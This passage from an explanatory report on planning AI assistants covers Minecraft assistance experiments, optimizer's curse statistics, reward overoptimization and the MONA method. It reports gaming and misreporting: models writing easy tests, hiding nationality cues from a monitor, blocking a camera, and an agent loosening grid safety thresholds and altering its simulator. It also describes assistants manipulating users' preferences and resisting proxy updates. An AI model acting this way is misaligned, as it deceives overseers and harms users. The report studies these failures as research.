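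They also trained one assistant with each of the eight builder models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximising builders did worst, while those trained with piKL builders did best overall. An assistant that has only seen perfectly efficient builders will misread someone who wanders or places a block by mistake.

The piKL builder's search assumes that the assistant will do nothing. This makes the builder closer to the solitary person described in the previous section than to the teaching one, although half of the recordings it is based on show people who had a helper. An assistant that trains with this builder can learn what a correction looks like, but has little chance to learn from someone who deliberately builds in an informative order.

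### Results with simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues ran two comparisons on houses that the assistants had not seen. The first used a builder based on imitation alone and compared AssistanceZero with PPO. The second used the piKL builder and compared AssistanceZero with autocomplete and with imitation of a human assistant. In the table, the builder's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

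| Simulated builder | Assistant | Builder's actions | House finished | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero, search off in use | 158 | 80.2% | 27.3% |
| piKL | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
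| piKL | Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| piKL | Imitation of a human assistant | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the builder's actions by 21% in the first comparison and 27% in the second, and more of the house was finished in both. The best version of PPO reduced them by less than 5%.

PPO can build a house well when given the plan. Without the plan, most of the blocks it places early in training are wrong, so the clearest training signal is that building lowers the reward. The builder's actions also affect the reward, which adds noise. As a result, the basic version of PPO learned to build almost nothing.

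Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of changes to PPO. The best assistant had no memory of earlier steps, received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and was rewarded only for its own actions. That kind of reward can give an assistant a reason to get in the person's way, as *Planning that changes the person instead of serving them* explains. With another combination, the assistant did so much damage that its net contribution was −14.4% of the house.

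### Where the advantage came from

The builder and AssistanceZero finished 80.2% of the house with the assistant's search switched off after training and 79.8% with it left on, a difference well within the margin of error. AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO therefore came from training.

However, the test covered only a small amount of search. AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations before each action during training but only 20 in the evaluation, about as many as an older graphics card could run in real time. A policy already trained on the results of 100-simulation searches has little to gain from another 20 simulations, but a much larger search might still have helped.

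AssistanceZero's training differed in its separate goal predictions as well as in search, but one of the PPO experiments suggests that these predictions don't explain its success by themselves. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the best version of PPO to predict the house as well, the builder still needed 191 actions and the assistant's share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. AssistanceZero's search uses goal predictions to choose actions, and PPO had no procedure for doing this.

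AssistanceZero also needed memory to do well. In a separate test, the builder needed 154 actions with the full version of AssistanceZero but 192 with a version that had no memory, which is no better than with the best version of PPO. Without the history, the network loses much of the evidence about the goal, so the search plans for the wrong house. PPO did best without memory, so it failed to use this information.

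AssistanceZero received more training than PPO. By the listed settings, it trained for about 8.2 million steps (500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 parallel games), while PPO trained for about 4.9 million. AssistanceZero also ran the network about 100 times per step for its simulations, or roughly 800 million runs just to collect experience. With the same amount of computing, PPO could have trained for far longer. It might not have improved much, since it had settled on doing very little, but a fair comparison would include the longer run.

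Planning during training is therefore the best explanation for the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. To isolate it, Laidlaw and colleagues would need to test a version of AssistanceZero with the same memory, predictions and training budget but no search.

### A weak opponent and a missing one

The imitation assistant had only nine recordings of a human assistant to learn from, all of the same player. It started from the autocomplete network, whose training contained no examples of helping. This lack of data may well explain its poor performance. Too little tuning is an unlikely cause, because Laidlaw and colleagues tested 540 combinations of settings.

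AssistanceZero used the same recordings indirectly. They helped create the simulated builder, which the assistant could then practise with for as long as the computing budget allowed. This is an advantage when recordings are scarce. It may not hold for a company that has thousands of hours of recordings of skilled people helping customers, because imitation would improve with more data, and nobody knows by how much. Repeating the comparison with 90 or 900 recordings would show whether the gap closes.

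The experiments don't include RLHF, the most common way to train commercial assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out because single movements are hard to judge, RLHF usually involves only one agent, and in language models imitation alone can come close to it. The last reason is weak here, since the imitation assistant built only 3% of the house, which left a lot of room for further training to improve it. As for the difficulty of judging single movements, people could have compared clips of several minutes instead, which would have given RLHF a usable signal.

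### Sixteen people building houses

In Laidlaw and colleagues' study with real people, each of the 16 participants built a different house, which none of the assistants had seen before. Each participant built their house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. Because people get faster when they rebuild the same house, the researchers balanced the order of the four conditions across participants. They also didn't tell participants which assistant they were working with.

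On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 3.5), compared with 1.7 (1.4 to 2.0) for the imitation assistant and 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) for the human player. AssistanceZero's average rating was about 60% of the way from the imitation assistant's to the human player's. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one session it built the walls one block too high, and when the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it helped remove the rest.

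These results show that an assistant trained with a simulated builder, based on recordings of just five people, can help other people too. They also suggest that imitating a skilled human helper was a sound goal, since a perfect copy would have scored about 4.0 and beaten AssistanceZero. The study did not test PPO or AssistanceZero with its search turned off, so the evidence that search helps during training but adds nothing during use comes only from tests with simulated builders.

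### Earlier tests of deeper search

In 2014, Fern and colleagues ran a cleaner test of search during use. They started with two small computer games, which 12 computer science graduate students played with an assistant. In the "doorman" game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold and has to open a door to enter each square. After each of the player's actions, the assistant can open one door. In the kitchen game, the player prepares one of eight recipes. The assistant can fetch, mix and heat ingredients but can't pour them, because pouring is irreversible.

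The assistant chose its actions with the QMDP rule, which averages the long-run value of each action over the possible goals. In the doorman game, the better of two versions cut the player's actions by 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the better version saved 64%. Fern and colleagues measured these savings against the shortest possible solution without help, so the benefit for people who take detours was probably larger.

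They then added look-ahead search to the same rule and tested it with simulated players, whose behaviour they had learned from the students.

| Game | Search | Player's actions saved | Seconds per assistant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | None | 54% | 0.031 |
| Doorman | Deepest tested | 62% | 2.61 |
| Kitchen | None | 64% | 0.013 |
| Kitchen | Deepest tested | 65% | 0.995 |

The task, the players and the basic rule stayed the same, so the difference comes from the search. The search had ideal conditions in the doorman game, because the model it used to predict the players also controlled them. Even so, it gained only 8 percentage points there and took about 84 times as much computing time. It made no significant difference in the kitchen.

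This comparison tests one benefit of planning. The QMDP rule already takes the whole task into account for each possible goal, so the added search helps mainly by tracking how the assistant's belief about the goal will change. Theory predicts that this tracking will help little when players reveal their goals as they move, as they do in both games. The results don't show that a myopic assistant would have done as well as the QMDP rule.

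Fern and colleagues also compared their method with an existing tool. When someone opened or saved a file, the tool suggested three folders that the person had used before, and didn't revise its suggestions if the person ignored them. The researchers replayed 810 recorded requests with a simulated user in a collection of 226 folders. The existing tool took 1.37 clicks on average. Revising the suggestions after each click reduced this to 1.34, considering every folder reduced it to 1.32, and doing both reduced it to 1.23. The standard Windows suggestion took 2.6 clicks, so most of the reduction came from the simple one-time prediction.

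### Tests of how to use a plan

Other experiments compare ways of planning. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had people control a robot together with an assistant. One version of the assistant predicted a single goal and blended the user's commands with its own movements towards it. The other averaged over possible goals with the QMDP rule. Users finished faster and gave fewer commands with the averaging method, but their opinions of it were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and staying in control. Several of the comparisons above measure only saved effort, so they would not detect this trade-off.

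In the 2017 follow-up, Javdani and colleagues compared the averaging method with an assistant that waits until it is confident about the goal. The averaging method again reached goals faster with less input from the user. When a person and a robot worked side by side, it also reduced idle time and collisions. Both methods can plan a route to a known goal, so the experiments favour using the whole belief about the user's goal over committing to one goal.

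*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) studies whether a planning assistant should act or only give advice. The assistant uses tree search to choose suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?", and infers the person's preferences and biases from the response. In one task, a simulated person puts together a day trip from 100 sights. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

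De Peuter and Kaski compared an assistant that gives advice with several that first learn what the person wants and then make the choices themselves. Over 75 runs, the advising assistant led to significantly better trips than all the others once the person had taken 18 or more actions. An assistant that could also change the trip directly did better than the others after 8 actions. Assistants that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, did significantly worse after 11 actions than one that inferred it.

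The other task was managing stock for a small business over 50 steps. The average rewards over 20 runs were:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Observe the person, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice or direct action, as the assistant chooses | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the person's preferences | 187.6 |

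Advice alone performed almost as well as an assistant that knew the person's preferences from the start, but the person had to make every decision. If the person was supposed to take only a few actions, it was better for the assistant to take over immediately. The better method therefore depends on how much the person's effort matters.

All the people in these tests were simulated. They were designed to compare each suggestion with their own idea and usually keep the better one, so they rejected most bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that this protection disappears if a bias leads someone to accept bad advice. Their assistants also used the same model of the person that generated the simulated behaviour, which makes the comparison between assistants even but probably overstates how well they all perform.

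### From blocks to language

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Minecraft results. Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to apply their method to language models, with messages as the actions and a written task description as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, perhaps after extra training on real conversations, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

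In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement without the tree search. They trained copies of a small language model through simulated conversations of up to five turns. The simulated user had a hidden aim, and two judge models that could see the aim scored the whole conversation. The copies had the same judges and training method and differed only in the simulated user. One trained with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model that had learned from real users' messages.

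In a study, 283 people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original model 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained with the more realistic user 58% of the time. On a test built from real conversations, the figures were 55% and 68%. Training with the realistic user helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, while the two trained assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also found that existing assistants performed worse when simulated users were more realistic, so tests with role-playing users can overestimate how helpful an assistant is.

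Training with a role-playing user can work, since CollabLLM helped real people. But the results of Suh and colleagues show that the choice of human model alone can determine whether training helps. If a planning assistant were trained with a realistic simulated user and a reactive one with a role-playing model, the planning assistant might do better for that reason alone. The results also make the extra training on real conversations, which Laidlaw and colleagues mention only as a possibility, look much more important.

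Other systems search while the assistant is in use. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, which combines a person's words with their actions. Suppose someone in a room with several red keys asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" An assistant that takes the request literally might pick up any of them. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant, infers the likely goal from what the person has done so far, and fetches the red key that fits. REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues for deciding when to ask, also compares possible futures while the assistant is in use, and it improved language models that had not been trained to do this. This is compatible with the Minecraft result, in which the policy had already learned from search.

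In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment, using only existing text and no model of what the programmer wanted. On difficult problems, it raised a simulated programmer's success rate by 192% on average compared with an imitation-trained assistant. A large improvement over imitation therefore isn't enough to show that planning is responsible. A test of planning in language assistants would also need to include comparisons with an empowerment-trained assistant like this one and with an assistant trained by RLHF.

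## Overreaching on a wrong estimate of what the person wants

In most of these experiments, people behaved much as the assistant's model predicted. In everyday use, an assistant will often have a worse model. An assistant *overreaches* when it relies on its reward estimate more than the evidence warrants.

The estimate can go wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong best guess:** the user wants Maine, but the assistant thinks Oregon is more likely.
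- **Overconfidence:** the assistant's probabilities are higher than the share of cases in which it is right.
- **Missing goal:** what the user wants is not among the possibilities that the model can represent.

A wrong best guess does little harm by itself. In the original Portland booking, the assistant's best guess is wrong for four users in ten. The assistant correctly gives that guess a probability of only 0.6, so it asks, and it scores 9 with every user.

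Overconfidence removes this protection. Suppose the assistant gives Oregon a probability of 0.99, although only 60% of the users who send this request want Oregon. It expects booking at once to bring

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8,

which is more than the 9 from asking. It therefore books, and the average result is 2. The assistant has lost 7 by skipping a question whose answer it valued at only 0.2. It has also lost the chance to find out that its confidence was too high, unless it keeps track of complaints and notices that they come from 40 users in 100 instead of 1.

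*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates results that are merely worse than the best possible from results worse than deploying no agent. By that standard, the overconfident assistant is wasteful but not harmful on average, because its average result of 2 is above the 0 from doing nothing. It would become harmful if fewer than half of these users wanted Oregon.

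If an assistant's model leaves out the user's actual goal, the assistant can ask any number of questions and still miss it. Suppose the user wants to visit a friend in Oregon who is away until Friday, but the assistant's model of the user's goals covers only cities. The assistant can ask about the city, get a truthful answer, become certain, and still buy a useless ticket for Wednesday. Bayes' rule can't raise a goal's probability from zero, so the assistant becomes more confident in whichever listed goal fits best, even though that goal is wrong.

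### Why search makes errors worse

A planning assistant picks the plan with the highest score, and a score can be high because the plan is good or because the assistant overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The option that looks best then has an average estimate of 0.85.

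The gap between the chosen plan's estimated and true value grows with the number of options. The best-looking of 10 equally good plans seems about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their figures that the gap shrinks when the true values lie further apart. This is because a clearly better plan is usually chosen for its true value rather than because it was overestimated.

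If the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the assistant picks, but the inflated score can still lead it to act when it shouldn't. Suppose every plan it considers is worth 8, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and leaving the booking to the user is worth a known 9. An assistant that considers one plan will wrongly make the booking itself 16% of the time. With ten plans, this rises to 82%, and with 1,000 the error is practically certain.

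Uneven errors do more damage. Suppose ordinary itineraries are truly worth 8, and the assistant scores them with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unusual itineraries, such as three separate tickets on three airlines, are truly worth 0. The assistant has seen few of them, so its scores for them have a standard deviation of 4. If it considers equal numbers of both kinds, the results are:

| Candidates of each kind | Chance of picking an unusual itinerary | Average true value |
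|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7.8 |
| 5 | 8% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 65% | 2.8 |

The scoring is equally accurate in all three rows. More search makes the result worse because the highest-scoring plans are increasingly the ones the assistant understands least.

Errors can also build up over time. If the reward estimate is too high by e at every step, the score of a long plan is too high by

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ),

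which is 10e for γ = 0.9 and 100e for γ = 0.99. This is the worst case, since errors that vary in sign partly cancel. But search favours the plans in which they don't cancel.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the reward estimate keeps an agent from its goal. The agent can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate state, and has to spend a long time in an ordinary state afterwards. If the estimate gives even a little credit for being in the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average estimated reward stays there and never reaches the goal. Similarly, a booking assistant whose estimate slightly rewarded having a fare on hold might, with a long enough horizon, keep renewing the hold and never buy a ticket.

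### What a correct prior fixes

The standard reply is that an assistant should not take its scores at face value. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends setting a prior distribution over the true values, updating it with the scores, and choosing by the resulting averages. If true values have mean μ and variance τ², and a score x has error variance σ², the corrected estimate is

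μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (x − μ).

The noisier the score, the more this pulls the estimate back towards the mean. For example, suppose itineraries are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A score of 10 then gives an estimate of 9.9 for an ordinary itinerary and 6.8 for an unusual one.

If the prior and error variances are correct, the correction removes the selection bias completely, however many plans the assistant compares. A plan's corrected estimate is the average true value of all plans with the same score, and the assistant chooses using only the scores. On average, the chosen plan's true value therefore equals its corrected estimate.

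To do this, the assistant has to know how good plans of each kind usually are and how unreliable its scores are for each kind. It also has to allow for errors that many scores share, such as a reward model's general tendency to score long answers higher. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, identifies Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the whole set of options. If there are enough comparable options, this helps the assistant estimate how good each kind of plan usually is.

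The reply doesn't cover the other errors. The assistant that assigns a goal a probability of 0.99 may be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model of the human. If the true goal is missing from the list, no set of probabilities over the listed goals is correct.

### Shorter horizons for less accurate models

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead than the task requires. They explain this as a form of overfitting. When the discount factor γ is 0, only immediate rewards count, so only one policy can be best, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies can be best, depending on the agent's model of the world. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best once γ is high enough. An agent with a high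 γ and little data is therefore likely to pick a policy that fits the noise in its data.

Let γ₀ be the discount factor of the task and γ the one used for planning. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with the estimated model is at most

R(γ₀ − γ) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + 2R / (1 − γ)² · √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n].

Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of observations for each state and action, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ = γ₀. The second is the loss from trusting the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ therefore usually lies between 0 and γ₀, and rises as data accumulate.

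They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with γ₀ = 0.99. The agent learned each problem from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour. At every amount of data, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose as the data increased. They found the same pattern in a tree-search planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

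This suggests that an assistant should plan cautiously with a new user and look further ahead as it gets to know them. This advice has two limits. The errors in these tests came from too little data, so they shrank as more arrived, but more data won't reveal a goal that the model can't represent. A shorter horizon also makes the assistant ignore the later benefits of asking questions and keeping options open, as the myopic assistant did when it bought the Oregon ticket instead of paying for the overnight hold.

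Planning further ahead doesn't correct overconfidence either. In that example, an assistant that is 99% sure it knows what the person wants expects a value of 9.8 from booking and 9 from the hold, so it books no matter how far ahead it looks.

### Preferences that the estimate leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an estimate that is correct about what it includes but omits some of what the person values. In the model, the person prefers more of every attribute of the world, but the robot's objective, or *proxy*, includes only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Giving up an attribute that the proxy omits leaves the proxy score unchanged.

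Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. The total value to the designers is the sum of all four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the proxy score keeps rising, but the total can rise only to 20, when all four are at 5. By the time diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and quality are at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, less than at the start.

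Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every fixed, incomplete proxy under two conditions. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad for the person, as happens when each further increase benefits people less. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits has enough room to fall. The person's utility then ends up below any given level, even if it rises at first. The result holds however the robot searches, as long as it continues until the proxy can't improve any further.

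They also examine two remedies. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, a suitably chosen proxy can only bring real gains. But the robot then has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever currently matters most to them. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't waste resources. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Both remedies slow progress, and the updates also take the person's time. They fail if the robot resists being updated, a problem discussed in *When a planning assistant leaves the decision to people*.

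*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that when an agent knows its environment very well and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes, the danger comes from its competence. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward counts power outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would probably never get its code accepted.

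Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a safe reward has to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want. It must identify enough safe outcomes that at least one will be achievable. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at most reveals something about a fixed group of similar outcomes. Human preferences are more regular than that. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike others, and reward learning can use this regularity. The theorem therefore shows how the danger could arise, but not how much information a real assistant would need.

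### Evidence from language models

The best evidence that stronger optimisation can backfire comes from *best-of-n* sampling, a simple form of search. A language model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the effect measurable by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model. It labelled the data used to train a second, proxy reward model, and also measured how good the results really were. When they optimised against the proxy, through either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed the formula

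R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. The formula implies that the gain peaks at some distance from the original policy and is gone by the time the policy has moved about 2.7 times as far.

Later work found the same pattern with newer models and measured actual task success. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked. As n increased, accuracy first improved and then fell, although the chosen responses had high reward-model scores. They attribute the fall to the reward model's errors on rare responses, as in the example with unusual itineraries. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of such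 methods, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it again for best-of-n.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that no amount of clever selection can overcome. If the reward model has a typical error of ε on the language model's own responses, the loss can be at least

¼ · √C · ε,

where C measures how rare good responses are. If only one response in 100 is good, C is 100. A typical error of 0.1 can then lead to a loss of at least 0.25, even with the best possible selection method. Search is therefore safer when the underlying model already produces good answers fairly often.

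Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They model responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons between responses and a divergence of at most K from the original policy, they prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

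where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit errors in the reward model. The logarithm grows slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 38%.

Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Because the divergence of best-of-n search grows with the logarithm of n, the relationship also implies, as a rough rule, that ten times as much preference data should support about ten times as many candidates.

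Most of these studies measure quality against a shared standard, such as a correct answer or a gold model's score. None tests an assistant's belief about a particular user. They also involve choosing between finished responses, so they provide evidence about selection but not about long horizons.

### What caution costs

Each way of limiting overreach gives up some help in cases where the estimate was right. The Portland example shows how to compare the two sides. Suppose an assistant often arrives at a belief of 0.99, and its developer lowers this to 0.9, which makes it ask every time. When 0.99 was correct, asking loses 0.8, the difference between 9.8 and 9. When the true rate was 0.6, asking gains 7. If a share s of these beliefs are wrong in this way, the change is worthwhile when

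7s > 0.8(1 − s),

which means when s is above about 10%. A developer can estimate s by checking how often confident guesses turn out to be right. Below that share, wider uncertainty mostly adds unnecessary questions.

Wider uncertainty can also help when the person has a goal the assistant hasn't considered, if the assistant reserves some probability for "something else". The assistant then has a reason to ask an open question such as "Is there anything I should know about this trip?" But the assistant can't calculate the value of the answer well, because it doesn't know what the answer might be.

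Cautious, or *pessimistic*, planning keeps the belief about what the user wants but rates plans lower when their value is uncertain. Its most extreme form chooses the plan with the best worst case. If the assistant can ask, this loses little value, because asking is worth 9 whichever city the user wants. If it can't ask, the extreme form does nothing whenever either city is possible, even when the assistant is rightly 99% sure of Oregon and booking would be worth 9.8 on average.

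Milder versions have smaller drawbacks. Huang and colleagues developed a selection method that stops favouring higher scores beyond a certain point. In their tests, its accuracy didn't fall as the number of candidates grew, and it sometimes beat the best result from ordinary best-of-n. But someone has to choose how cautious it should be. The hedging method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* adjusts how strongly it selects for high scores, aiming to stop near the point where true quality peaks. Finding that point requires some measure of true quality, which is easier to get for mathematics than for a user's travel preferences.

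The simplest remedy is to optimise less, by considering fewer candidates, stopping training early or keeping the policy close to the original model. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with the right limit on optimisation, even a reward containing very little information can produce a better result than an uninformed policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that some suitable reward and limit exist, but it does not show that a given reward has a useful limit or how to find it. They acknowledge that limiting capabilities also limits how useful the system can be. This loss is greatest in tasks such as medical research, where people want the system to find something they would not have thought of.

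### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to keep the benefits of a long horizon without letting the assistant search for long-term strategies on its own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, target *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward for something the designer didn't want. Where ordinary reinforcement learning counts all later rewards, MONA adjusts each action according to only

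rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. A purely myopic assistant would never learn to pay for the overnight hold, but a MONA assistant would if the overseer could see why it was sensible and rewarded it enough.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

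- **Writing code:** a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs.
- **Reviewing loans:** a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, without alerting a monitor. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
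- **Pushing boxes:** an agent in a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

In the box game, longer training horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating.

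Approval has to be based on a prediction rather than the outcome. In one version of the loan test, approval for a summary depended on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The trained model again learned to signal nationality, because this improved the decision. An overseer who rewards actions for their results will therefore also reward hidden strategies that work.

MONA's main drawback is that the assistant doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single action, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers. An assistant could still try to win approval by misleading the overseer about one action. In January 2025, MONA's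 developers advised against using it for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and monitoring could catch most reward hacking.

For a personal assistant, MONA replaces one estimate of the user's preferences with another, the overseer's. The overseer may fully understand a plan and still not know that the user's friend is away until Friday. MONA therefore protects against strategies that nobody would approve, but not against a misunderstanding that the overseer shares.

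### Whether reactive assistants escape

Training a reactive assistant may optimise against an estimate just as much as a planning assistant's search does. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning had the same problem as their best-of-n search. AssistanceZero with its search switched off still follows a policy that was trained using search, so if the search exploited errors in the estimate, the policy would have learned to do the same.

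Training a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses, without an explicit reward model, doesn't solve this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained this way also get worse if training moves them too far from the original, and that the formula by Gao and colleagues describes the pattern well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length. Correcting the training for length didn't stop the decline.

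Pure imitation partly avoids this problem. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes from those that evaluate actions directly, and imitation is the second kind. An autocomplete system has no reward estimate to exploit, so it has no incentive to look for plans that people would never try. It can still copy human mistakes. If the travel agents in its training data usually booked Oregon without asking, it will do the same.

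In practice, the other reactive assistants differ from planning assistants in when the optimisation happens. A developer can test a stored policy before release, knowing that the amount of optimisation behind it won't change. An assistant that searches during use can optimise more whenever it gets more computing power. A reward estimate that worked well in tests with 20 candidate plans may therefore fail when the same assistant compares 1,000.

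## Planning that changes the person instead of serving them

A perfect model of the person would prevent overreach, but a planning assistant could still raise its score by changing what the person wants. It predicts how the person will react to each action, so choosing an action also means choosing the reaction. Suppose the Portland assistant can send a message praising Oregon. Reading it is worth −0.5 to the user, and the assistant correctly predicts that everyone who reads it will then want Oregon. Sending the message and booking Oregon scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, compared with 9 for asking. The assistant gains this advantage by changing what four users in ten wanted, without making any error about them. By the preferences users held before the message, booking Oregon is still worth only 2, so the plan is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

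In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define an assistant as influencing a person if the person's preferences over time follow a different probability distribution from the one they would have followed had the assistant done nothing. The assistant has an *incentive* to influence if every policy that is optimal for its objective influences the person. Influence in this sense doesn't have to involve a mistake or harm, since a good teacher also influences students.

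The same comparison applies to what a person sees and what they can do. It requires defining what "doing nothing" means, which is easy for a booking assistant but hard for a news feed, because a feed has to show something.

### Changing what the person wants

Carroll and colleagues drop the assistance game's assumption that θ never changes. They let each action affect both the next state and the next θ, which here covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences.

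In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterward. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing them for three steps totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

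No policy is best by the standards of both Bobs, so someone has to decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Preferences that count | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob, even with a horizon of one step |
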